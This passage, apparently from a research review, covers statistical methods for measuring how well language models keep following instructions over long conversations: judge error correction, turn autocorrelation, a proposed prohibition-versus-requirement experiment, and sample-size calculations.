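Results from studies that check only the last answer depend heavily on the request in the last message, and Gamage's closing request makes bullet points a natural way to answer. In DriftBench, the final message is a request for a full proposal with set sections, while the earlier ones are requests for changes to a draft. In 76 conversations that Kruthof scored at both turn 5 and turn 6, the score for considering alternative designs rose by 1.42 points out of 4. The new request is probably the reason, since one more turn could hardly explain a rise that large, so Kruthof warns against comparing such scores between the final proposal and earlier drafts.

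The length of the answer matters too. If each line has a 1% risk of containing something forbidden, 82% of 20-line answers comply, but only 55% of 60-line answers do:

$$0.99^{20}\approx0.82 \qquad 0.99^{60}\approx0.55$$

Longer proposals don't seem to explain why pressure lowered adherence scores in DriftBench. Pressure lowered the score by 0.325 points compared with the neutral condition, and by 0.337 after Kruthof adjusted for the length of the final proposal.

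Whether to adjust for answer length depends on the purpose of the measurement. A researcher who wants to know whether the rule has weakened should compare answers of similar length, but the unadjusted rate is better for an operator who wants to know how often customers will see a violation.

### Programs, model judges and people

A program that checks answers may apply a prohibition too literally, but it applies the same test at turn 5 and turn 25. A model judge can reject answers that comply and accept answers that don't.

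Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for both. Let p be the share of answers that the judge accepts, q₁ the share of compliant answers it accepts, and q₀ the share of violations it rejects. The estimated true compliance rate is:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In SEQUOR's check of its judge, the judge correctly identified 88.3% of compliant responses (q₁) and 98.8% of violations (q₀). With those error rates, a reported compliance rate of 60% would correspond to a true rate of about 68%, and the average fall of 26 points with one rule would be about 30 points after correction.

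But the correction doesn't work for SEQUOR's highest scores. Gemma 3 4B scored at least 93.5% at turn 1 in one regime, which the formula turns into an impossible 106%. The judge probably rejects fewer compliant answers in the benchmark than it did in the check.

Correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison between models worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges whose error rates depended on which model had written the answer. In a test that included biology questions, applying the same correction to two models ranked the more accurate one lower with high confidence.

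Comparing early and late turns carries a similar risk. Suppose true compliance is 90% at both turn 1 and turn 50, and the judge always rejects 98% of violations. It accepts 95% of compliant answers at turn 1 but only 85% at turn 50, because the later answers are longer and harder to check. The reported compliance rate then falls from 86% to 77%, although the model's compliance has not changed. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of answers from each depth. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting a confidence interval narrower than ten points takes about 200 human-checked answers.

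High agreement between two checkers can also be misleading when violations are rare. Programs could check 104 of DriftBench's 234 hard constraints, and their verdicts matched a model judge's in 96.3% of 2,981 comparisons. But Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.16. Both checkers passed almost everything, so chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement.

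Human raters are not a perfect standard either, as their disagreements in DriftBench show, but they can catch violations that a judge misses. They found violations in 30 of 109 proposals, and the judge gave only five of those 30 a score that indicated a clear violation.

### Fifty answers are not fifty independent tests

SEQUOR has 200 conversations of 50 turns in each test, or 10,000 answers per model. They contain much less information than 10,000 separate conversations would, because a model that breaks a rule at turn 30 will often break it again at turn 31. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, uses a formula from climate research to estimate how much is left. If ρ is the correlation between neighbouring turns, n answers are worth roughly this many independent ones:

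$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

If the correlation between consecutive answers is 0.5, a 50-turn conversation provides about as much information as 17 independent answers. In Schessl's data, 42% of the associations that looked statistically significant no longer did after correction for this kind of correlation. The problem is general, but the percentage may be very different for rule-following, because the data came from only five users and mostly covered other properties of conversations.

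One solution is to calculate uncertainty by resampling whole conversations instead of single answers, as Varshney and Yadav do. Another is a mixed-effects model, which gives each conversation its own baseline. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions, uses one with baselines for both the conversation and the persona. Gamage's regression has a term for the model but none for the conversation, so it does not account for the fact that verdicts on different rules can come from the same answer.

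Testing each depth in a separate conversation avoids dependence between turns, but it can't show whether a model that follows a prohibition early in a conversation still follows it later in the same one. Another option is to copy one conversation and insert the test request at turn 2 in one copy and at turn 25 in the other, which keeps the comparison within the same conversation.

### A test that would separate the explanations

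None of these studies can separate all the proposed causes, because each changes several things at once. A better test would start with one rule worded in two ways:

- **Prohibition:** "Never write numbers in digits, except prices."
- **Requirement:** "Always write numbers in words, except prices."

Both instructions call for the same answer, and a program can check compliance by searching for digits outside a price. The researchers would have to decide in advance whether a numbered list breaks the rule. They would also need more pairs, including some about content, such as "suggest no dishes with meat or fish" and "suggest only vegetarian dishes", because a result from one pair could be due to its particular wording.

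In the neutral version of the test, the user asks why rice turns sticky. In the inviting version, the user asks for a recipe with weights and oven temperatures. A third request, for a shopping list with prices, tests the rule's exception for prices. The model is over-applying the rule if it writes "four pounds fifty" in the list but "£4.50" in a copy of the conversation without the rule.

The researchers could then vary the conversation itself:

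| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The request straight after the rule in a fresh conversation, or at turn 25 | Whether the model could follow the rule in the first place |
| 25 short turns, 25 long turns, or one long document of the same length | Whether turns or tokens matter |
| The model's own replies, or the same replies with every violation corrected | Whether the model copies its mistakes |
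| The rule, or neutral text in its place | What the model would do anyway |
| The test request, or a recall probe in a separate copy | Whether the model can still state the rule |

If attention to the rule fades as the text grows, compliance should fall even after a single long document and when every earlier reply is correct. If copying earlier replies is the main cause, correcting those replies should prevent most of the fall. If Gamage's claim about prohibitions is right, compliance should fall more steeply for "never write numbers in digits" than for "always write numbers in words". If compliance falls equally for both rules, and only when the user asks for weights and temperatures, the request matters more than whether the rule is phrased as a prohibition.

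Two more arms would cover corrections and withdrawals. The correction arm can reuse the design with the planted korma recipes, replacing the cashews with a reply that uses digits, and test the model either immediately after the correction or at turn 25. In the withdrawal arm, the user says at turn 10 that digits are fine again. By turn 25, the model should use digits as often as it does in conversations that never had the rule.

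### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in compliance from 90% to 80%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula. With different conversations at each depth, they need:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.9\times0.1+0.8\times0.2)}{(0.9-0.8)^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.25}{0.01}=196$$

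That is about 200 conversations per depth, or 400 in total. With Gamage's usual 30 per group, the same formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a decline only if compliance falls from 90% to about 61%. With the 25 answers per model and depth in StateTrack-Bench, compliance has to fall to about 58%. Studies this small can easily miss a decline that would matter to users.

Testing copies of the same conversation at both depths reduces the number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide to testing language models, recommends such paired comparisons and gives a formula for them. It depends on how many conversations change in each direction. If 15% go from obeying to breaking the rule and 5% go the other way, the calculation is:

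$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.15+0.05-0.10^2)}{0.10^2}\approx149$$

The usual test for such pairs is McNemar's, which uses only the conversations that changed. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the exact conditional version has considerably less power than most alternatives. Gamage used an exact version to compare the two kinds of rule within each group.

Other choices increase the number of conversations needed. If a model judge with the error rates from SEQUOR's check replaced the program, the 10-point fall would appear as 8.7 points in the reported scores, and the researchers would need about 380 conversations per depth instead of 196.

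Testing whether prohibitions fade faster than requirements is also more demanding than testing whether either fades. Suppose compliance with the prohibition falls from 90% to 80% while compliance with the requirement stays at 90%. Detecting that difference takes four groups, one for each wording at each depth, and the uncertainty of all four adds up:

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.09+0.16+0.09+0.09)}{0.01}\approx337$$

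The central comparison therefore needs about 1,350 separate conversations per model.

They should also be different conversations. Running 20 scripts ten times each produces 200 conversations, but if the results for the same script have a correlation of 0.3, these are worth only about 54 independent ones:

$$\frac{200}{1+(10-1)\times0.3}\approx54$$

Miller found that ignoring such groups can make a result look more than three times as precise as it is. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour. A model that obeys a rule 60% of the time at its normal temperature might obey it every time at temperature zero.
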